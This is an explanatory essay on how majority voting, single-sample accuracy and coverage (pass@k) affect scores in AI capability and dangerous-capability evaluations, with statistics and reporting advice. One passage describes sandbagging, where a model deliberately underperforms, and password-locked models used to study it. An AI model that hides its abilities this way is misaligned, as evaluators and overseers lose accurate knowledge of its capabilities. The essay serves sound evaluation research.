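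In a test for dangerous capabilities, a score that is too low is much worse than one that is too high, because the developer may release a dangerous model without protection. A score that is too high only leads to tests or safeguards that the developer did not need. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, notes that developers may therefore choose to test too many models in depth rather than too few.

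A low score is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of the company's 2024 tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, argues that a test can rule out a capability only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. The critique also gives several reasons why a model that seems to fail might have done better with a different set-up. Voting is one of the easiest changes to try.

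### The argument for voting

The argument for using maj@k in a capability test is that a user can take a vote without knowing the answer, and that voting removes errors the model makes only occasionally. If both are true, a voted score should be closer than a single-sample score to what the model can deliver.

Majority voting is practical for questions with short answers, where each vote is cheap. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks. The best model on GPQA Diamond cost about half a cent per question, so 64 votes would cost about 35 cents. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where a model carries out tasks at a computer's command line, one attempt by the best model cost $2.61. Sixty-four attempts would cost $167 and produce 64 different sets of files, with no common answer to count.

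Much of what an attacker needs is more like the second case. Someone trying to grow a virus needs a protocol and advice on what went wrong, and no two replies will word these the same way. The user could turn some of these problems into closed questions, such as which of four temperatures to use, and take a vote on each. But on a multiple-choice biology test that work is already done, so a voted score doesn't measure whether the user could do it.

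The second premise is incomplete because voting also removes occasional successes. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT agent in 2025, it picked out questions that the earlier model o3 had answered correctly at most three times in ten. If a model gives one particular wrong answer to such a question more often than the correct one, a majority vote over many samples will almost never return the correct answer. An evaluator who worries that a score is too low can therefore make the problem worse by replacing single-sample accuracy with maj@k, particularly on questions at the edge of the model's ability.

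Even on questions where the vote helps, the conclusion goes further than the premises. Voting brings the score closer to what the model can deliver only if random slips are what was holding it back. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, divides failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them:

- Spurious failures, such as a truncated prompt or a refusal, have little to do with ability, and one fix works on almost any task.
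- Real failures, such as bad reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix on one task that may cause trouble on others.

METR asks evaluators to correct spurious failures even when they first appear in the final test, but to let real failures stand if a serious attempt to fix them on practice tasks failed. It calls these categories informed guesses that it had not yet confirmed by experiment.

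Whether voting corrects a failure depends on how often the failure happens and whether the wrong answers match, not on where it falls in this classification. If a model puts its answer in the wrong format in one reply out of ten, the other nine will usually decide the vote, but a prompt that is missing its last line makes every reply worse.

### Failures that recur in every sample

Changing the prompt can raise a model's score more than voting does. With a prompt that led LaMDA-137B to write bare equations, voting raised its GSM8K score by only 1.5 points. Switching to a prompt that led it to reason in sentences raised its score by about 12 points without voting. An evaluator who used only the first prompt would have missed this larger gain.

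Voting can't supply a missing tool either. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* describes how a Google security team connected GPT-4 Turbo to specialised debugging tools several months after the model's release. The model's score on a cyberattack benchmark rose from roughly 5–25% to 75–100%, depending on the task. Tools do not always help. The US AI Safety Institute found no clear effect when it gave o1-preview and other models specialised software for DNA cloning. Human experts had used such software in an earlier test, and o1-preview's lack of it had seemed a likely reason for the model's low score.

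Refusals can be just as consistent. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* (the report published with the models), versions of both models trained to comply with unsafe requests scored above 20% in every category of a set of long-form questions on biological threats. The versions intended for release refused every operational planning step. More samples from those versions would only have produced more refusals, so evaluators remove the cause of the refusals. OpenAI also switched off its biological content filters for outside testers, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

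A system can change during a test. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the agent stopped running long chains of searches and calculations and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on two sets of biology questions fell below o3's. Voting over the short answers would have made the scores steadier, but they still wouldn't have measured what the agent could do with longer searches and calculations.

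A model might also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. A vote can expose this if the correct answer is still the model's most common one. Suppose a model knows the answer to a four-option question but deliberately gives it only 40% of the time, choosing each of the other options 20% of the time. By the sharper bound used earlier, a majority vote over 100 samples still returns the correct answer at least 90% of the time. If the model instead gives the same wrong option every time, it scores zero however many samples the evaluator takes.

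Researchers study this problem with password-locked models, which they train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. *The Elicitation Game* used such models to compare elicitation techniques, and METR suggests running the whole evaluation procedure on one to see whether it recovers the hidden ability. Voting does not recover the ability if the locked model gives consistent wrong answers.

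A clear gain from voting shows that a single sample understated what the model could do for a user who asks repeatedly. But the lack of a gain does not show that the evaluation has elicited everything the model can do. A model's score can be the same with 64 votes as with one because the model has mastered the test, because it is guessing blindly, or because it is capable but its prompt is broken.

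No technique could prove that elicitation is complete, so METR's evaluators instead declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to find one. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that this method can still underestimate a model if a fixable weakness never shows up as a specific failure, or overestimate it if an evaluator dismisses a real failure as spurious.

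The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving a margin for techniques that people discover after release. It also advises developers to match their effort to the people they are worried about, since a well-funded group can do things that a lone novice can't. Voting takes so little money and skill that almost any of these people could use it on short questions.

### Three scores and three users

Single-sample accuracy, maj@k and coverage describe what three different people would get from the same model.

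| Score | What the user does | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy | Asks once and acts on the answer | One reply |
| maj@k | Asks k times and takes the most common answer | k replies with answers that can match |
| Coverage (pass@k) | Tries each of k answers until one works | k replies and a way to recognise a correct one |

Which of two models is more useful can depend on how many times a user asks. In SecureBio's test of ten very hard biology questions, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card. The agent was clearly more useful to someone who asks once. But if o3 had a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer on about eight questions, on average. If it had a 30% chance on five questions and no chance on the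 others, the figure would be about five. In either case, a user who could recognise the right answers might have got more of them from ten tries per question with o3 than from one with the agent.

How many a vote would have found depends on o3's wrong answers, which the average does not describe.

Answers are easy to check in some fields. A capture-the-flag challenge is a hacking exercise in which the model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and finding the text confirms that the attempt worked. OpenAI therefore has good reason to report coverage for these tasks. Given 12 attempts at each, o3 completed 59% of the professional-level challenges.

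A pass@k score also depends on how it is calculated. OpenAI ran 16 attempts per challenge and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". With the standard formula, a challenge solved once in 16 attempts counts as 0.75. If the phrase means that OpenAI picked 12 attempts that included the success, the same challenge counts as 1.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that early warning requires measuring best-case performance, or what an agent can do with enough resources to work around incidental failures. When success is easy to recognise, this is a reason to prefer coverage to a vote. A vote discards a rare success, but one success may be enough for an attacker with 12 tries.

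On multiple-choice questions, coverage is a much worse guide to capability, since 12 blind guesses at a four-option question have a 96.8% chance of including the right letter. The imagined user also makes little sense here, because someone who can tell which of four options is correct needs at most four checks and no model. Majority voting avoids the guessing problem, because a vote over blind guesses is no more accurate on average than a single guess.

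### Reading the Capability Frontier study

The Capability Frontier study, subtitled *Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*, reports an average reduction in errors of 82%. This figure comes from coverage, not voting, and it doesn't mean that ordinary scores leave out most of what models can do, as the subtitle could suggest.

Fowler and colleagues collected ten replies from each model to each question and compared several ways of using those replies against the best single model on each benchmark. One was an oracle that sends each question to the model with the highest chance of answering it correctly. This removed 54% of the best model's errors on average. Another oracle picks a correct reply from all the models' replies whenever there is one. This removed 66% of the errors with one reply per model and 82% with ten.

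Average accuracy rose 12.8 percentage points, from 82.4% for the best single models to 95.2% with ten replies from every model. The average cost per question rose about 55-fold, from $0.17 to $9.34.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Best model for each question | Any of ten replies from each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 35.8% | 49.1% | 77.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.8% | 49.0% | 74.2% |
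| MedCalcBench (medical calculations) | 70.5% | 86.4% | 96.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% |

A user with a good set of tests could approach the programming result, but not the GPQA Diamond result. The oracle reached 100% there with one reply from each model, but under the same rule 21 blind guessers would average 99.8%, and would score 100% on the 198 questions about 62% of the time. The perfect score also includes the seven questions on which the experts for *FindTheFlaws* disagreed with the question writers.

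Fowler and colleagues say that the second oracle assumes a judge that makes no mistakes and costs nothing, and that real judges would reduce the gains. They also correct the first oracle for luck, because when an evaluator picks the model with the best record over ten noisy runs, some of the winners will have been lucky. Without this correction, the 49.1% on BigCodeBench would have been 53.6%. The study is good evidence that different models succeed on different questions, but it does not establish how much a user without an answer key could benefit from those differences, and it did not test a majority vote.

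### What developers report

OpenAI has used voting in biological risk tests since at least 2024, under the name consensus@k, which means the same as maj@k. It reported that GPT-4o scored 69% at consensus@10 on multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the practical details people usually learn from experience in a laboratory. A chart published with o1-preview the following month seems to show GPT-4o at 66.7% on that test and o1-preview at 69.1%. The apparent improvement between the models is about as large as the difference between OpenAI's two scores for GPT-4o. That difference could come from a change in the number of votes, the questions or the model version.

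In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared what seven developers had disclosed about repeated sampling in their tests for dangerous capabilities. The table gives the entries for four of these developers from the institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

| Developer | Repeated sampling in tests for dangerous capabilities |
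|---|---|
| OpenAI | consensus@32 for multiple-choice biology, pass@12 for hacking challenges, often pass@1 for AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | pass@30 for hacking challenges, pass@5 for long-form virology |
| Google DeepMind | None mentioned |
| xAI | No tests reported |

OpenAI's choices roughly match the three users. A vote is the more realistic measure for a novice, who can't check a biology answer, but an attacker doesn't need one because they can see whether a hack has worked. Anthropic uses pass@5 for virology, which counts as a success if any of five long answers is good enough. That fits an expert better than a novice, and it is the more cautious choice for ruling out a capability.

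Voting also complicates comparisons with people. On the tacit knowledge questions, OpenAI gives human baselines of 80% for a consensus of experts and 63% for a PhD expert at the 80th percentile. A consensus of experts combines what different people know, whereas 32 replies from one model are all samples from the same answer distribution. A voted score of 70% would therefore not show that the model does better than a strong expert when each answers once.

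OpenAI's system cards give clearer evidence of a move away from multiple-choice questions than of a decision to stop voting. The *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, says the company rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols as short-answer questions, which it calls harder and more realistic. The *GPT-Rosalind 5.5* system card, from 2026, uses the same short-answer version. A plain vote does not work on such answers. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, a UK institute post by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, also points out that multiple-choice tests are easy to score but give a less complete picture.

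A few points gained by voting may not change the decision about safeguards. None of the models in the ChatGPT agent card beat the expert consensus on the tacit knowledge questions, and OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI still applied the safeguards for its High capability level as a precaution, because each recent model had come a little closer to the threshold. By August 2026 it was treating GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna as High in both biology and cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*.

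Readers outside AI companies often can't tell how a score was produced. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a published checklist and found that none gave full details of its elicitation procedures. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without those details, a claim about capability is only a claim about one test configuration. It also notes METR's finding that on some agent tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

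The best-known dispute over voting concerned a mathematics test, AIME 2025. In February 2025, xAI reported that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on it and Grok 3 mini 90.8%, ahead of OpenAI's models. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) identifies both scores as cons@64, another name for maj@64, and gives 77.3% for Grok 3 without the vote. OpenAI employees objected that xAI's chart showed no cons@64 score for o3-mini.

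The 16-point difference equals about five of the competition's 30 problems. The voted score fairly measured what Grok 3 could do with 64 tries and no answer key, but it could not show that Grok 3 was better than a model that had answered once.

People who repeat a voted score can also easily omit that it came from a vote. Longterm Wiki's *AIME 2025* page ranks Grok 3 first of seven models, listing its 93.3% under "accuracy" without mentioning a vote. Its score without voting, 77.3%, would put it fifth.

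## How to design and report an evaluation that uses votes

xAI's chart would have left little to argue about if it had given both a single-answer score and a cons@64 score for every model. Evaluators must plan for this before testing, because the choice between an average, a vote and coverage affects how many answers to draw and what to save. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to pick the method that fits what they want to measure and to document their choice.

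Evaluators should also fix k, the temperature and the tie rule before they see the final scores. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the questions to tune such settings and keeping the rest for the reported result. On GPQA Diamond, that would leave about 50 of the 198 questions, and a score near 50% would then have a standard error of seven percentage points. For a benchmark this small, it is better to tune on other questions, such as those from an earlier year's exam, and report the score on the whole benchmark.

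### A pilot with two answers per question

Before paying for 64 answers per question, an evaluator can draw two. Liu shows how much they reveal about a larger vote. The pilot estimates two quantities: μ, the single-sample accuracy, and ν, the share of questions on which both answers are right. Together they give the pooled correlation between replies:

ρ = (ν − μ²) / [μ(1 − μ)].

Suppose the pilot covers 1,000 yes/no questions. Both answers are right on 532, exactly one is right on 336, and both are wrong on 132. Then μ is 0.70, ν is 0.532 and ρ is 0.2.

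A vote of three is right with probability 3p² − 2p³ on a question with success probability p. Its accuracy on the benchmark therefore depends on the average of p², which is ν, and on the average of p³, which two answers cannot measure. But the first two averages limit the third, and this gives a lower and an upper bound on three-vote accuracy:

lower = μ + s · [2μ(1 − ρ) − 1]

upper = μ + s · [2μ + 2ρ(1 − μ) − 1],

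where s = μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ). In the example s is 0.168, so three-vote accuracy lies between 0.720 and 0.787. Three votes must gain at least 2 points over one answer and cannot gain more than about 9.

Both ends of the range are possible. A vote of three has an accuracy of 0.720 if the model is always right on 32% of the questions and has p = 0.56 on the others. Its accuracy is 0.787 if the model is never right on 8% of the questions and has p = 0.76 on the others. With a very large number of votes the order reverses, and the first model reaches 100% while the second reaches only 92%. By Liu's formula for unlimited votes, other models that fit the same pilot could end up as low as 49%. Two answers per question therefore predict the accuracy of a vote of three well, but predict the modal ceiling very poorly.

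The lower bound is above μ exactly when pairs with one correct answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. The example passes this test, because 336 is more than twice 132. On a single question, the two kinds of pair have probabilities 2p(1 − p) and (1 − p)², so the first is more than twice as likely as the second when p is above 1/2. The test therefore applies Condorcet's threshold to the whole benchmark. Questions that the model always gets right don't affect the result, because they produce neither kind of pair.

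A pilot can also show that voting is not worth the extra samples. On a task with two possible answers, three votes can change accuracy by at most half the share of questions on which exactly one of two sampled answers is right. Qwen2.5-7B at a low temperature, the model with a correlation of almost 0.98, had only 51 such questions out of 8,192. Three votes could change its accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points, or 0.46 after Liu allowed for sampling error in the pilot.

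Sampling error matters more when the evaluator wants to guarantee a gain. Liu had Llama 3.1-8B judge whether two questions meant the same thing, using 6,144 pairs of calls. The estimates alone implied a gain of at least 1.68 points from three votes, but the guaranteed gain fell to 0.70 points once he allowed for error in μ and ν. When he added a third call on 1,024 of the examples, the observed gain was 3.22 points. A pilot on 200 questions would often be too small to show whether voting raises or lowers the score.

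The two-sided bounds hold only for tasks with two possible answers. With more options, the lower bound remains valid, but accuracy may exceed the upper bound because the correct answer can win without a majority. Passing the test still guarantees a gain, apart from sampling error, but a model that fails it may also gain from voting. In Liu's experiment with Qwen3-14B on 496 GSM8K problems, the first two answers were both wrong on 32 problems, and only one of them was correct on 23. The model therefore failed the test by a wide margin, yet a plurality vote over nine answers raised its accuracy from 91.89% to 93.25%.

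### More samples or more questions

Suppose an evaluator can collect only 2,000 replies and wants to estimate a model's single-sample accuracy on a certain kind of question. Drawing one reply to each of 2,000 questions is much better than drawing ten replies to each of 200, because replies to the same question largely repeat the same information about how hard that question is.

Bay and Yearick measure this with a formula from survey sampling, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. If n replies to a question have a pooled correlation of ρ, their effective sample size is

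n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Each reply's score has variance μ(1 − μ), and each pair of scores has covariance ρμ(1 − μ), so the average of n scores has variance μ(1 − μ)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. An average of n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent scores would have the same variance, so this number is the effective sample size. As n grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

The table shows the standard error of a benchmark score when accuracy is 0.7 and the correlation is 0.5.

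| Questions | Replies per question | Effective replies per question | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.2 points |
| 200 | 10 | 1.8 | 2.4 points |
| 200 | 10,000 | 2.0 | 2.3 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 point |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Bay and Yearick estimated correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 for two Llama models on GSM8K and MATH, using the logs from *Large Language Monkeys*. The 10,000 samples per question gave about as much information about the benchmark mean as two independent samples would. An evaluator who treated 256 replies per question as independent would report a confidence interval about 11 times too narrow.

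These standard errors describe how well the score predicts performance on other questions of the same kind. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls this generalized accuracy, as distinct from benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the set. For benchmark accuracy, differences in difficulty between questions add no error, and more replies per question keep reducing the standard error. Ten replies to each of the 200 questions give a standard error of 0.7 points instead of 2.4. A report should therefore state which kind of accuracy its interval describes. NIST found that some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond but not in generalized accuracy.

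Extra replies are also more useful for comparing two models than for scoring one, because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, and much of the variation in difficulty cancels when they are compared question by question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 programming problems. With one reply per problem and no pairing, two models have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging many replies per problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

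That benefit comes from averaging scores, which leaves the expected score unchanged. Voting changes the expected score, as Wang points out, so maj@k is not a less noisy estimate of single-sample accuracy. The maj@k score is also noisy. With many votes, the remaining uncertainty about the score on similar questions comes from which questions are in the benchmark, and more votes cannot reduce it.

Coverage can be an unstable basis for ranking models on a small benchmark. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ran 11 models 80 times on each of four sets of competition problems. They propose a Bayesian estimate that initially treats every success probability as equally likely. If a model gets c of n replies right on a question, the estimate is (c + 1)/(n + 2), and the model's score is the average over questions. This score always ranks models in the same order as their average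 accuracy, but its uncertainty formula also works for small n.

Their ranking settled after about 44 trials per question on one benchmark and 27 on another, compared with roughly 70 and 49 for pass@k. On two AIME sets, the pass@k ranking often failed to settle at all. Part of that difference arises because Hariri and colleagues treated the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 trials as the true one. A model can rank higher by coverage than by average accuracy, and in that case the pass@k ranking would differ from theirs no matter how many trials were run.

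They also advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. This rule is cautious because two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping when the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, while a direct test of the difference needs only 2.8. The intervals treat the questions as fixed, so they describe accuracy on that benchmark. The estimate can replace pass@k or average accuracy but not maj@k, because it does not account for which wrong answers agree.

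### Estimating maj@k from stored answers

A single run of 64 answers per question is enough to estimate maj@k for every smaller k, by averaging the vote over all sets of k answers. For k = 9 there are about 27.5 billion such sets per question. Gui and colleagues found a way to compute the exact average from the answer counts without listing the sets:

1. Suppose the set contains r copies of the correct answer. If the pool has c copies, there are C(c, r) ways to choose them.
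2. Go through the wrong answers one at a time and choose how many copies of each to include, never more than r. Keep track of how many ways there are to fill the remaining k − r places, and of how many wrong answers, t, also have exactly r copies.
3. Multiply the number of ways by C(c, r), and divide by t + 1 to account for the tie.
4. Add up the results for every r from 1 to k, and divide by the total number of sets.

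For Henry's ten answers at k = 3, this gives the same 0.46 as going through all 120 sets.

Evaluators often use randomly selected sets instead of the exact method. In Gui and colleagues' tests, 2,000 random sets gave typical errors of 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points and usually took longer.

Twelve stored answers form 220 sets of three. These sets overlap heavily, so averaging the majority-vote score over them removes the luck of which answers the evaluator picked but adds no new evidence. When k equals the number of stored answers, there is only one set, so the evaluator should store considerably more answers than the largest k they want to report.

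*Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* is a good example. It computes coverage and the vote from the same stored answers and states how it treats ties and unreadable replies. It also notes that the two scores must be equal at k = 1, which gives an easy check on the code. With random tie-breaking, a vote over two answers should also score the same as a single answer if every reply is readable.

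All of this requires recording the answers themselves. Gui and colleagues calculated how much information is lost when a log keeps less, using nine-answer votes from four configurations of reasoning models on SuperGPQA.

| What the log records | Width of the range of possible voted scores |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong for each reply | 16.3 to 33.5 points |
| Also the number of unreadable replies | 11.4 to 21.5 points |
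| Also the number of answer options | 7.8 to 14.0 points |
| The count of every answer | 0 |

Even the third kind of log was not enough to determine whether 17 votes beat nine on average for any of the four configurations. Storing the normalised answer from each reply solves this problem and takes almost no space. Storing the full reply is better, because the evaluator can fix a faulty extraction rule without running the model again. NAAIMES recommends keeping complete logs together with the model version, the provider, the prompt and the sampling settings.

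The report should also state how the evaluation treats unreadable replies. Gui and colleagues compared leaving them out of the vote with counting them all as the same wrong answer. On SuperGPQA and GPQA, where such replies were rare, the choice changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. On an older collection where 23% of the replies were unreadable, the choice changed one score by 49 points.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tests models on legal documents, uses a stricter rule. A label must appear in more than half of all replies, counting unreadable ones in the total, and a vote without a winner is marked wrong. If one of three replies is correct and the other two are unreadable, the vote fails under this rule but succeeds under the rule in *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion*. Either rule is defensible. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* fixed its rules before computing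 any voted scores, so those scores could not influence the choice.

### What to report

Every model in a comparison should have the same k, because the ranking can depend on it. In one of Liu's comparisons, Phi-4-mini at a high temperature scored 0.86 points below Llama 3.1-8B at a low temperature when each model gave a single answer, but 1.04 points above it when each had five votes. Both rankings are valid, and the better choice depends on whether the user will sample one answer or take a vote over five.

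The baseline should also be the same for every model, namely the average accuracy of the replies that went into the vote. This baseline isolates what voting adds, but a user may have better options. In Liu's test with randomly varied prompt wording, three votes brought Phi-4-mini to 81.15%, while a single answer to one direct prompt scored 84.28% on the same examples. A report that recommends voting should therefore also include the best single-answer set-up the evaluator found.

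A report should give single-sample accuracy, maj@k and coverage together, all computed from the same replies, so that readers can see how much voting raised the score and how often a correct answer was sampled but lost the vote. If the evaluator used adaptive stopping, the report should also give the average number of replies per question, since k is then only a maximum.

The report should state the temperature, other sampling settings, and the rule for ties. Tie rules matter most when k is small and even. If a model is right 70% of the time on yes/no questions, two votes score 70% with random tie-breaking but 49% if ties count as wrong. With nine votes on GSM8K, Liu found that choosing randomly among the tied answers and taking the earliest one differed by only 0.1 points. Song and colleagues give a tied vote its expected score instead of drawing an answer at random.

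Confidence intervals for a gain should be paired, meaning that the evaluator subtracts the two scores on each question and computes the standard error of those differences. If a vote corrects R single answers and spoils D among N questions, the standard error of the gain is

√[(R + D)/N − ((R − D)/N)²] / √N.

In Ku's LSAT test, the small DeepSeek model gained 3.9 points on 77 questions, with a 95% interval from −6.6 to 14.4. GPT-5 gained only 1.7 points on the larger set, but its interval runs from 0.9 to 2.5, so its gain is much better established. Questions that share a source, such as several about one passage, are not independent, so the interval calculation should treat each such group as a unit.

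The report should also give the gain as a share of headroom, so readers can compare models with different numbers of errors left. This share needs an interval too, especially when few errors remain.

At the other end of the scale, a raw score includes points from guessing. The usual correction for questions with m options is

chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

The chance-corrected score is 0 for random guessing, 1 when every answer is correct and negative for a model that does worse than chance. *None of the Others* (2025), a paper on memorisation in multiple-choice tests, calls it Cohen's kappa and uses it to compare subjects whose questions have different numbers of options. An accuracy of 32.5% becomes 0.10 with four options and 0.25 with ten. If the number of options varies within a benchmark, the evaluator can correct each question's score and average the results,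 as *MuseBench* (2026) does for questions about audiovisual art. A wrong answer then scores −1 on a question with two options and −0.11 on one with ten.

The 0.10 happens to equal the share of questions that the guessing model described earlier could answer without guessing. The slight-preference model had the same score, so chance-corrected accuracy is a fairer scale but doesn't measure that share. The same formula works for maj@k, which has the same chance baseline, but not for coverage, whose baseline is 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k.

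On multiple-choice questions, the evaluator should shuffle the options before each reply, so that the vote does not reinforce a position bias, and count votes by the chosen option's content, not its letter. To find out whether shuffling itself helps, the evaluator can compare this vote with a vote over the same number of replies with the options in their original order, as Song and colleagues did. They also report both how often all eight answers agreed and how often those unanimous answers were right, because a rule that trusts only unanimous answers can look accurate just because it answers fewer questions.

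### Matching the method to the starting score

NAAIMES warns that benchmarks that are too easy or too hard are not useful for comparing models. Voting does not fix either problem, but it can help diagnose them. The table shows what an evaluator can learn from a vote in each range, and which other steps are likely to be more informative.

| Single-sample score | What a vote can show | What to do instead, or as well |
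|---|---|---|
| Near chance | A clear gain shows that the model has some information about the answers. No gain is ambiguous, because the model may be guessing, may prefer particular wrong answers or may have a faulty prompt. | Check the prompt and the unreadable replies, shuffle the options and give chance-corrected accuracy. Add questions, or use an open-ended version of the test. |
| Middle | The gain shows how much accuracy the model loses to occasional errors, and the curve over k shows roughly where voting stops helping. | Start with a two-answer pilot. Then report all three scores at several values of k, and look at individual questions to see where voting hurts. |
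| Saturated | A gain shows that some of the remaining errors are occasional. No gain suggests that they recur, but a difference of one or two questions may be chance. | Check the answer key on questions that every reply gets wrong, then move to a harder benchmark. |
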